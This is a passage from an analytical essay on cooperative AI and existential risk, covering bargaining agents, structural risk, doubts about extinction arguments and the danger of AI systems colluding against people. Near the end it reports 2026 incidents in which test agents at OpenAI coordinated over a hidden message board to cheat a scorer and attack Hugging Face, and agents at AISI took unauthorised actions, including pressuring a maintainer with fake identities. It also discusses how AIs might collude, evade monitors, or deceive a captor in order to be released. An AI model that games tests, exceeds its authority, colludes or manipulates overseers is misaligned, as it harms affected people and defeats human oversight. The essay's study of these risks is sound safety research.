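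Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes what such help might look like. Krier, who works at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines personal AI agents that negotiate thousands of small deals. If your child has asthma, your agent could charge delivery trucks for using your street, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. Ten thousand residents could also bargain with a polluting factory as a group, without the months of organising this would take today. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many such disputes privately if bargaining were cheap enough.

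Others share parts of this hope. In a programme thesis for ARIA, Obadia (2026) envisions agents that faithfully represent people and can negotiate and check agreements for them. Forethought expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find good deals and hold one another to account. The economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that agents will make transactions much cheaper, though it says the results will depend on whether agents can work across different companies' platforms.

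Making negotiation easier does not make people honest about what they would accept. Suppose three homeowners would sell to a developer for at least 10, 20 and 30 respectively, and the developer would pay up to 50 for each house. Krier proposes that they give their minimum prices privately to a program, which makes the developer a single offer. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price. But if that price is the highest of the three minimums, the third homeowner can claim to need 45 and get 45 instead of 30. If all three exaggerate too much, the sale falls through.

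Krier also accepts that agreements need a court to enforce them, that a government can break its own promises, and that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly virus. His proposal is therefore most convincing for disputes within a well-governed country. Many of the existential scenarios involve rival states, which have no court above them.

Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 discussion, agrees with Davidson that honest AI advice would be enough to prevent most disasters, even between states. He points out that a few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, so they could stop competition that was about to kill everyone. He adds that this might fail if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

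Another participant in the discussion suggested that leaders might still go wrong by assuming that an AI that is better than people at many tasks is also good at handling a military crisis. The AI might then sincerely advise them to threaten automatic retaliation, leading to Critch's Flash War. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand control to a system so bad at predicting the consequences. The other participant replied that leaders might be able to recognise this weakness only because researchers had already studied how AI systems behave in conflicts. That is a good reason to do some research on cooperation before relying on AI for advice.

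In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Jan Kulveit expects companies and governments to have better AI representatives than ordinary people. Today, someone suing a large company can sometimes outsmart it, because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to a system running on far more computing power. A company's agents could also work together more easily than those of thousands of people who want different things. Kulveit thinks that personal representatives would help, but that people would still need something like a state to protect their power.

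Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who favours such representatives, argues that self-interest would be enough to keep some people in power. Shareholders and politicians want to keep their influence, so they would check whether a new arrangement threatened it. They could let AI make the decisions and still choose how to spend the profits. One critic answers with an example of two competing groups of people and AI systems. The first tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while the second adds that people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives each week, the first wins and its people may lose control. This result depends on human control greatly slowing a group's growth in power. If it slows growth as little as Christiano thinks, the second group falls behind gradually and has time to seek an agreement.

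There may also be no stable middle ground between well-aligned and badly misaligned AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagines millions of AI systems working on alignment for years, at more than 100 times human speed. If they are aligned well enough to make progress, each generation could help align the next one better. Critch had considered a similar idea in 2021 and doubted that rough alignment would be enough for it to work. He also thought that what counted as aligned might depend on other people's bargaining positions.

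### Evidence that would help to settle the dispute

Christiano and Shah's case would be stronger if companies could use AI that reports bad news and returns control on request without falling behind less careful rivals. It would also be stronger if honest warnings from such systems persuaded competing companies or governments to slow down together. Critch's case would be stronger if boards received clear warnings and wished their rivals would stop, but still kept removing human checks.

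Failures of today's AI systems often fit both views. If a company rushes out a product that hides problems from its users, the product is misaligned, but competition may be the reason the company released it. Researchers could separate the causes by running a simulated market that ends badly and then changing one thing at a time. In one run, they could replace the agents with ones that faithfully serve their own users, without changing the competition. In another, they could keep the original agents but let the companies make binding agreements. Christiano would expect the first change to prevent the disaster. If only the second did, that would favour Critch. Shah would expect either change to make the disaster much less likely.

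## The objection that the danger is human rivalry or speculation

Some critics see nothing new in the danger of AI systems competing on behalf of rival owners. Fear of rivals has always led governments to build dangerous weapons and companies to cut corners. On this view, AI gives them another way to do so, and the remedies are treaties, regulation and antitrust law. Other critics see no evidence that such competition, however ruthless, would kill everyone or permanently end human control.

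A person can believe that the danger comes from human rivalry without believing that existential risk is speculative, and vice versa. A historian might blame governments for a coming war and still expect nobody to survive it. An economist might think AI creates new kinds of competition but expect limited damage.

### An old problem with old remedies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI competition as a familiar problem. They expect AI to spread gradually through existing institutions and to remain under human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that the core of their thesis is this account of how technology and society interact, not any particular forecast.

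Companies in many American industries, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, have competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think they did so because other people bore most of the cost of accidents. Suppose a safety valve costs a steamboat company $1,000 a year and prevents $5,000 of expected injuries, but the company would pay only $400 of that. It saves $600 by leaving the valve out, and a more careful rival has to charge higher fares. If the courts make companies pay for every injury, leaving out the valve costs $4,000 more than fitting it, so companies stop competing in this way.

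Self-driving cars seem to fit this pattern. Waymo was cautious and became the safest company in the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Social media doesn't fit. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators responded slowly, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. Critch's Production Web looks more like social media than steamboats, since its board members cannot tell whether the companies are still serving people.

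Regulators also need time, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the two looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools for predicting sepsis, for example, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

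Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason to expect a race between countries, because a country that tolerates unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But they explicitly leave out military AI, so their argument does little to answer the fear of war between AI-equipped states, where the bargaining problems are most serious.

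Part of that rivalry may rest on a mistaken belief. An analysis published by Lawfare argues that policymakers who speak of an AI "race" wrongly assume that either the United States or China will win lasting influence by building a powerful system first. Weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries that could build them, so any lead would be temporary and bring little reward. Leaders could correct that belief without any research on cooperative AI.

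Treaties may be harder to arrange for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own software. That would require many agencies to cooperate, which they don't think the American government is good at. The essay is about deliberate misuse, but this difficulty matters for rivalry too.

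### Structural risk

Rivalry and technology are hard to separate, because technology changes what rivals have reason to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing AI risks into misuse, in which somebody behaves unethically, and accidents, in which a system does something unintended. Their counterexample is the European railways of 1914, which worked as intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some scholars think this helped to cause the First World War, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

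Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this kind of danger structural, because it comes from the incentives and relations among actors. One test is whether the danger would have been much the same if a single person had behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where finding out why the slope was so steep may be more useful than finding out what set it off.

AI can increase existing pressures toward conflict. If it helped one country locate another's hidden missile submarines, both might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Competition and other pressures on developers can also make AI more dangerous. Before the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to brake. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive car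 would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The Uber crash is a mixed case. The engineers could have prevented it by leaving the brake on, although the same pressures might have led to a different crash later. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category. On this view, it is useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, but it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural.

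The essay's main author later came to think that even this vocabulary was mostly confusing, because disasters often result from a mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah objects that "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

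Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a harm is structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and no change to just one of them would have prevented it. The paper leaves such harms out of its scope. By definition, aligning one system would not prevent them, but aligning all the systems involved might, so Christiano can accept that structural risks exist and still put alignment first.

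Zwetsloot and Dafoe agree with much of the objection about human rivalry. They want more social scientists and historians to work on AI, and they think norms and institutions are sometimes the only effective remedy. Legislatures and courts can change the incentives within a country, but rival states have no such authority above them. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". States have still sometimes agreed to restrain themselves, as they did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

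### What AI changes about rivalry

Proponents can accept this history and reply that AI changes the rivals. AI systems act faster than people, are harder to understand, are far more numerous, and have authority that people used to keep for themselves, though most of these are differences of degree.

Governments were already hurrying because of railway timetables in 1914, and trading algorithms moved too fast for people to follow in the flash crash of 2010. Extra speed is dangerous mainly because it pushes people to delegate decisions.

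AI could make a rival state's decision-making more or less opaque. Kennedy could not read Khrushchev's mind, and outsiders rarely know how a foreign ministry reaches its decisions. An AI system may reason in stranger ways than a human leader or a ministry, but engineers can examine its internal workings and run copies of it through thousands of simulated crises. But a rival state would benefit only if it had access to the system, which the owner might refuse.

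The risks of having many agents interact are not new either. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled from earlier classifications, warns of networks of agents that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", which is also true of people in a crowd. Hammond and colleagues warn that copies of one model may fail together, but ordinary software has the same weakness, since one virus can infect millions of identical computers.

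In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one participant feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents and depend on them too much to "just turn it off". The dependence is more worrying than the number, because people can switch off even a million agents that they do not need.

Delegated authority is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind from earlier arms races. Governments and companies have always delegated decisions, but to people, whose power to refuse is one of the restraints that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken. If machines both made the decisions and carried them out, a rivalry could continue without the consent, or even the survival, of the people who started it. The Soviet Dead Hand system came close to this for one decision, nuclear retaliation, but no earlier arms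 race as a whole worked this way. The difference appears only when delegation is extensive, since a program that drafts advice for a general leaves the old restraints in place.

The objection is still right that the process starts with people, who decide how much authority to hand over. A treaty could require human approval for the most dangerous decisions. If Christiano is right that AI systems will face much the same coordination problems as people, existing institutions are also a sensible model. But each side would have to check that the other was keeping a person in charge, and governments do not yet have a reliable way to do this. Research on verification and commitment could help, so technical work is still worth doing even if the rivalry begins with people.

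### From bad outcomes to extinction

The research group AI Impacts lists multi-agent dynamics in its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) examine this argument in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, an AI Impacts page they mark as incomplete. Their examples are modest. If AI tools made it easier to compare prices, a company that treated its workers well might lose customers over a very small price difference. Competition might also force companies to use AI to find more effective pesticides whose harms are harder to trace.

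Grace and her co-authors offer two counterarguments. Even if AI makes such competition more destructive, the effect might be far too small to threaten humanity, and they "do not know of a case where the outcome is that bad". AI might also improve matters, and it isn't obvious that the harm would outweigh the improvement.

Better information about who is ahead could discourage an arms race. Suppose winning is worth 100 and racing uses up resources worth 30. If each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to both. If one side learns that its chance is only 10%, racing is worth 10 − 30 = −20 to it, so it drops out and the leader can slow down without being overtaken. But in at least one formal model of AI races, better information can increase the danger.

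The possibility that AI will improve matters weakens the prediction of disaster more than it weakens the case for research. If the same technology could either calm or inflame a rivalry, people have a reason to study what makes the difference. AI could also improve matters on average while raising the risk of extinction. It would do both if, for example, it cut the chance of an ordinary major war this century from 40% to 20% but raised the chance of a war that nobody survives from 0.1% to 0.3%.

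The missing precedent is harder to interpret, because people could not know of a case in which their own species had died out. Tegmark and Bostrom make this point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005): all observers find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous its past was. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes the effect with a toy model. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and *Q* the chance that people survive it. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is then

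*PQ* ÷ (*PQ* + 1 − *P*)

Suppose there were 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe that its people had a 10% chance of surviving. About 500 planets would have a catastrophe, and people would survive on about 50 of them. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only about 9% would have a catastrophe in their history. People who estimated the danger from those histories would put it at 9% when it was 50%.

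This bias is large only for events that leave very few survivors. A nuclear war would probably have left people to record it, so the decades without one since 1945 are evidence of how well nuclear rivals avoid war. If rivalry had often come close to killing everyone, there should also be a record of near-extinctions. The 2007 paper mentions one possible near-extinction, but its cause would have been a volcano, not rivalry. By one speculative hypothesis, only about 1,000 people survived that eruption, about 74,000 years ago.

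The survivorship argument removes a reason for confidence, but it is not evidence that the danger is high. Tegmark and Bostrom found a way to estimate the frequency of cosmic catastrophes that avoids survivorship bias, but it covers only events unrelated to human activity, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk from AI.

Proponents have a better reply, which is that the conditions are new. No past rivalry involved machines that could decide and act without people, so history would be a poor guide even if no species had ever died out unobserved. But this also makes past wars weak evidence for the proponents' own prediction. Their case has to rest on a mechanism that would make a bad outcome irreversible, and Grace and her co-authors are right to ask for one.

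### Speculative and improbable risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because further research is unlikely to show that such a war was impossible.

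They apply the label to catastrophic misalignment. The label seems to fit extinction through cooperation failure equally well, since it is unclear whether any realistic failure could cause it. They also discuss slower harms from people and companies pursuing their own interests with AI, such as greater inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

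Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of existential risk. An insurer can use records of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a comparable set of past events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The same criticism applies to Critch's extinction percentages.

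The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is also hard to estimate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project accepts that the risk from AI is harder to estimate, but considers this a difference of degree.

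It also compares the dismissal of speculative risks to early arguments about COVID-19. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a camp of "base-raters", who doubted the worst forecasts because the world does not usually change very quickly. The pandemic forecasts came true, although they depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The group argues that people who are very unsure about a danger should not behave as if they were sure of being safe.

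This shows that a speculative risk need not be improbable, but not that extinction through cooperation failure is probable. Epidemiologists in March 2020 knew of earlier pandemics and could watch the number of cases grow. Researchers have no comparable series of growing cooperation failures that ends in extinction. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm.

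David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wants a higher standard of argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the claim that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He replies that money is useful for many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. He adds that people could lose power in several senses, some of them well short of an existential catastrophe.

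Thorstad names power-seeking and runaway self-improvement as the two central arguments for existential risk from AI. He does not discuss failed bargaining, but his standard applies there too. The models of bargaining failure give much stronger support to the claim that two systems might hold out for a better deal than to the claim that they would hold out until nobody was left alive. Proponents can answer that if both systems have made commitments they cannot withdraw, a bargaining disaster can happen without either one wanting a catastrophe or even thinking it acceptable.

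A common defence of the existential argument is that even a small probability would be enough, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Thorstad calls this move *the nontrivial probability gambit* in a December 2025 post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He asks why the figure should be as high as 1%. One can invent any number of terrible futures, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all come true.

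The risk estimated by the argument about cooperation failure depends heavily on how likely a failure is to be irreversible. Suppose there is a 90% chance that many AI systems will act for different parties, a 70% chance that good behaviour by each will then not be enough, and a 40% chance that cooperative capabilities will not arrive in time. If the chance that one of the resulting failures is irreversible is 1%, the overall risk is about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. If that chance is one in a million, the overall risk is about 1 in 4 million. Both sides could therefore agree on the first three numbers and still disagree about the overall risk by a factor of 10,000.

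The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers that people can reasonably start from different views about what is plausible, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. He adds that a house fire may be worth insuring against even if it is implausible, in the sense that the owner does not expect one. This is a fair reply to anyone who ignores a risk merely because it is unlikely. But insurers can set a premium because they know roughly how often houses burn down. Nobody has comparable records for existential cooperation failures, so a government cannot use the analogy to work out how much to spend on preventing them.

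Thorstad also worries that concern with extinction makes it harder to get money and attention for other dangers, such as the militarisation of AI (*Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025). This complaint applies less to cooperative AI than to research that matters only if extinction is possible.

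## The objection that AI systems may cooperate too well

Some critics think AI could well kill everyone, but fear that research on cooperation would make this more likely. The story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name shows why. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Both talk, for the same reason that the two countries hoarded medical supplies. The suspects' failure to cooperate benefits everyone else because it helps the police catch criminals, and a device that let suspects make binding promises of silence would do a lot of harm.

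### Bargains that leave people out

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the systems cooperate with one another and not with people. They would not have to like each other, because each would get more from a share of the world's resources than from fighting the others.

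In one of his examples, engineers ask one AI to design molecular machinery and a second to check the design for traps. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The engineers hope that the checker will expose the designer, since it has no use for staples. But even without knowing that the checker wants paperclips, the designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it gets half the universe by approving the design and nothing by exposing the designer.

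In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), an essay partly written by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argues that people could not join such bargains. A clever agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, it defects, because the rock will do the same thing either way. An AI would have much the same reason to defect against people who cannot tell an honest AI from a dishonest one.

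Suppose someone has locked up an AI and offers to release it in return for half the universe. Once free, the AI gets half if it keeps the bargain and everything if it breaks it. Honesty is therefore the better strategy only if the person is more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. A person who inspects the code, guesses that there is a 50% chance of honesty either way, and accepts those odds would release both kinds equally often, so the AI can expect twice as much from treachery. Another superintelligence might be able to tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. Soares adds that an AI could hide part of its mind where only other superintelligences could read it, which would let it prove its honesty to them and still cheat people.

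Soares does not think a trade between people and such an AI is strictly impossible. But he argues that anyone who understood an AI well enough to trust it to keep its side of a bargain could probably use that understanding to build one that helped people unconditionally. He also expects that in practice the AI would manipulate its captor long before they made any bargain.

This argument depends on the systems having goals that conflict with people's. If the 20 systems faithfully served 20 owners, as Christiano hopes, their bargains would serve those owners too, although everyone else might still lose. The systems must also be able to verify each other's commitments, but rival companies have good reasons to keep their systems' workings secret. Cooperation could also fail because even very intelligent systems may lock in incompatible demands, as Clifton's work on bargaining failure suggests.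 But largely the same abilities would let two AI systems avoid a war and strike a deal against people. The systems might also cooperate until people had lost power, then fight each other.

### Safety that depends on distrust

The engineer K. Eric Drexler draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to treating advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he proposes dividing large tasks among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the work. People would not need to trust any single system, as long as the systems did not collude.

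Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion by choosing the right conditions.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | few systems take part | many systems take part |
| Defectors | the scheme works without everyone's help | one defector can ruin the scheme |
| Similarity | the systems share a history and objectives | their histories differ and some objectives conflict |
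| Communication | any system can contact any other | information flows only through limited channels |
| Repetition | the systems interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know that these conditions hold | they know little about their situation |

Differences between AI systems can make a conspiracy among them much less likely to succeed. Suppose 20 systems check a plan, any one of them can expose a trap in it, and each has an 80% chance of joining a conspiracy. The chance that all 20 join is about 1% (0.8^20) if they choose independently, but 80% if they are copies of one model that always choose alike.

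Yudkowsky would reply that such schemes stop working once the systems can reason about one another's code. Drexler's argument is stronger for systems that cannot yet do this, and it requires only that some arrangements resist collusion. But he assumes that designers can control what information each system receives.

If Yudkowsky is right, superintelligent systems will work out how to cooperate without anyone's help, so cooperative AI research could do harm mainly by giving weaker systems that ability sooner. The research could do more harm if Drexler is right, because the safety he describes would last only as long as the systems could not trust one another.

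### What the field's founders concede

Dafoe and colleagues discuss the downsides of cooperation in a section of the field's founding paper. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, but it may harm everyone else. Criminals use reputation systems to find reliable partners, and bidders collude to cheat an auctioneer. Greater unity within one country can endanger its rivals. Societies therefore forbid some kinds of cooperation, including sharing answers in an exam.

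Many cooperative abilities are also useful for coercion. Understanding others helps an agent find their weaknesses, and learning to seem honest helps it lie. The overlap is clearest for commitment, because the same device can make either a promise or a threat credible.

Suppose company A can build a machine for 4 that is worth 15 to company B, and A asks B to pay 10 in advance. Once A has been paid, it can save 4 by building nothing, so B refuses. A solves the problem by depositing 5 with a program that destroys the deposit unless A delivers the machine. Failing to deliver would now cost A 5, more than the 4 it costs to build the machine, so B can safely pay. A gains 6 and B gains 5.

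Now suppose A demands 10 from B and threatens an attack that would cost A 4 and B 15. Attacking after B refuses would cost A 4 and gain it nothing, so B ignores the threat. But A can deposit 5 with the same program, which will destroy the money if B refuses to pay and A fails to attack. A would then rather spend 4 on the attack than lose the 5, so B believes the threat and pays 10 to avoid losing 15.

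The third problem is that researchers may not be able to train AI agents to cooperate without teaching them to defeat or coerce others. Dafoe and colleagues note that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperation within them. Making teams of AI agents compete may therefore be a good way to teach cooperation, but they would also learn to defeat outsiders. Coercion can itself be part of useful cooperation, since a legal contract works partly because the courts will punish whoever breaks it.

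### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a very hard cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Engineers repairing the service in early July wiped the messages without realising their significance, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

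Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents sent about 70,000 messages.

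The agents divided up the work and offered each other help. Some ended their own tests early so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent stopped because it had no authority to interfere with a real company's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

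All this began as an attempt to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods. The version OpenAI was using did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

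OpenAI describes the search for answers online as a primary driver of the incident, while the outside investigators stress that the agents already had the answers and mostly joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests, and *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) states that the company had switched monitoring off on purpose. The company later found that its usual product settings made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This suggests that ordinary safeguards help a great deal, though it doesn't show that they would contain a more capable group of agents.

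The investigation covered only one week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential material, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot judge how much the wording encouraged the agents to persist.

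The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

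One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Anderson describes this as coordination between Mythos 5 agents across separate runs. That is fair, but taking up an earlier agent's offer involves much less coordination than the joint planning at OpenAI.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so these agents did not escape. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

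Neither incident resembles a bargain between rivals. Most of the agents at OpenAI were copies of one model and had similar goals, and one agent's success did not require another's failure. According to Greenblatt, deceiving people also rarely seemed to be one of their goals. The OpenAI incident is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction about 20 superintelligences with different goals.

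It is better evidence about Drexler's conditions. Many agents took part, which should have made collusion harder, but they were similar and could communicate freely, and the scheme continued even though a few refused. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but the isolation failed. Designers who relied on isolation in a more dangerous setting would need to find any channels between the agents before the agents did.

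### Agents that defer and agents that fight

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats both incidents as cases of collusion. But he warns against focusing only on collusion, because training that prevents one kind of failure may cause another.

Companies already train agents to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for a coordinating agent. A subagent that questioned every instruction would be of little use, so this training rewards deference. Anderson suggests that agents trained this way may also defer to agents with no authority to instruct them. OpenAI likewise believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents applied lessons from multi-agent training in situations where they were supposed to work alone. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that had no multi-agent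 training.

A small change in how readily AI agents defer to one another could have a large effect. Suppose each agent that adopts a bad plan tells 20 others, and each of those has a 4% chance of adopting it too. Each agent then recruits an average of 0.8 others, and a plan that starts with one agent reaches about five on average before it dies out. If the chance is 6%, each agent recruits an average of 1.2 others, and the plan can spread through the population.

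Making agents more stubborn is the obvious remedy, but it can lead to conflict. An agent that resists all outside influence may treat a colleague with a different task as an obstacle, and may also resist human correction. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude threatened its rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a shared task lets agents gain by claiming credit for others' work or hiding their own.

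Anderson thinks that adding another AI to watch for bad behaviour would not be enough. If collusion still earns high rewards, training will favour agents that collude in ways the monitor cannot detect. He recommends monitors from a different family of models, for much the same reason that Drexler wants his checkers to differ.

A group of agents that cheats on a test is still far from a threat to humanity. Anderson expects groups of rogue agents to become more ambitious, because agents need help to reach large goals but can often reach modest ones alone. Attempts to shut such groups down would also leave the most persistent and best hidden ones. He admits that the evidence from OpenAI is mixed, since the agents needed help but never aimed at anything more ambitious than passing their test.

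### Which abilities favour peace?

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons. They also point out that evolution and history have tended to favour larger cooperative groups over smaller parasitic ones.

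These arguments are better suited to ordinary welfare than to extinction. Yudkowsky fears that the gains would not be widely shared, because AI systems would learn to bargain in ways that people could not follow. Gains in coercive skill also cancel out less reliably when threats are destructive. Dafoe and colleagues answer that nuclear deterrence has restrained leaders, but it would have to work every time. Evolution does not protect outsiders either, since the cooperation among a wolf's cells makes the wolf dangerous to sheep.

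Dafoe and colleagues therefore ask whether researchers could concentrate on abilities that help cooperation more than they help coercion. They suggest, among other things, commitments that several parties make together, such as legal contracts. In the example of the two companies, B would sign an agreement about the machine but not one about the attack, so a program that accepted deposits only with B's consent would allow the promise and block the threat. It would not prevent collusion, because the members of a cartel all consent and their customers' consent is not required.

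They also suggest hardware that can verify an agent's observations. Verification could help rival states keep a treaty, but it also lets the paperclip and staple systems trust each other. The safest kind would produce evidence that people could check, perhaps with simple tools. If Soares is right, people who understood an AI's commitments well enough to check them would also be close to knowing how to build an AI they could trust. Verification that people can use is therefore worth developing on almost any view of the danger, though a kind that only machines can use might leave people worse off.

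Trusted mediators are a third candidate. A mediator could tell two friends who prefer different concerts which one to attend, but it could also help companies fix prices. At OpenAI, one agent organised much of the effort to hide the cheating. A mediator would be safer if people appointed it and recorded the deals it arranged, and if it refused deals that harmed anyone not represented. Safe Pareto improvements have a similar weakness, since they protect only the parties to a conflict.

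Fairness towards outsiders addresses the problem most directly. Suppose two AI systems can each gain 10 from a deal that makes bystanders lose 30. Under a narrow definition, the deal is successful cooperation because it improves the two systems' joint welfare. An agent that gave bystanders' losses equal weight would refuse. But ordinary competition also harms outsiders, as when a new bakery takes customers from an old one, so the agent would need to know which harms to count. It might also lose business to less scrupulous agents unless customers or regulators rewarded its restraint.

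A narrower norm would require agents to tell a responsible person when other agents propose something forbidden. The agents who left the group at OpenAI did so quietly, which protected nobody. If each of the 1,200 agents there had independently had only a 0.1% chance of reporting the group, the chance of at least one warning would have been about 70%. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so the real figure might have been much lower. The norm is still attractive because it would let a few dissenters expose a conspiracy, which is one of Drexler's conditions for making collusion hard.

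### Would companies build these abilities anyway?

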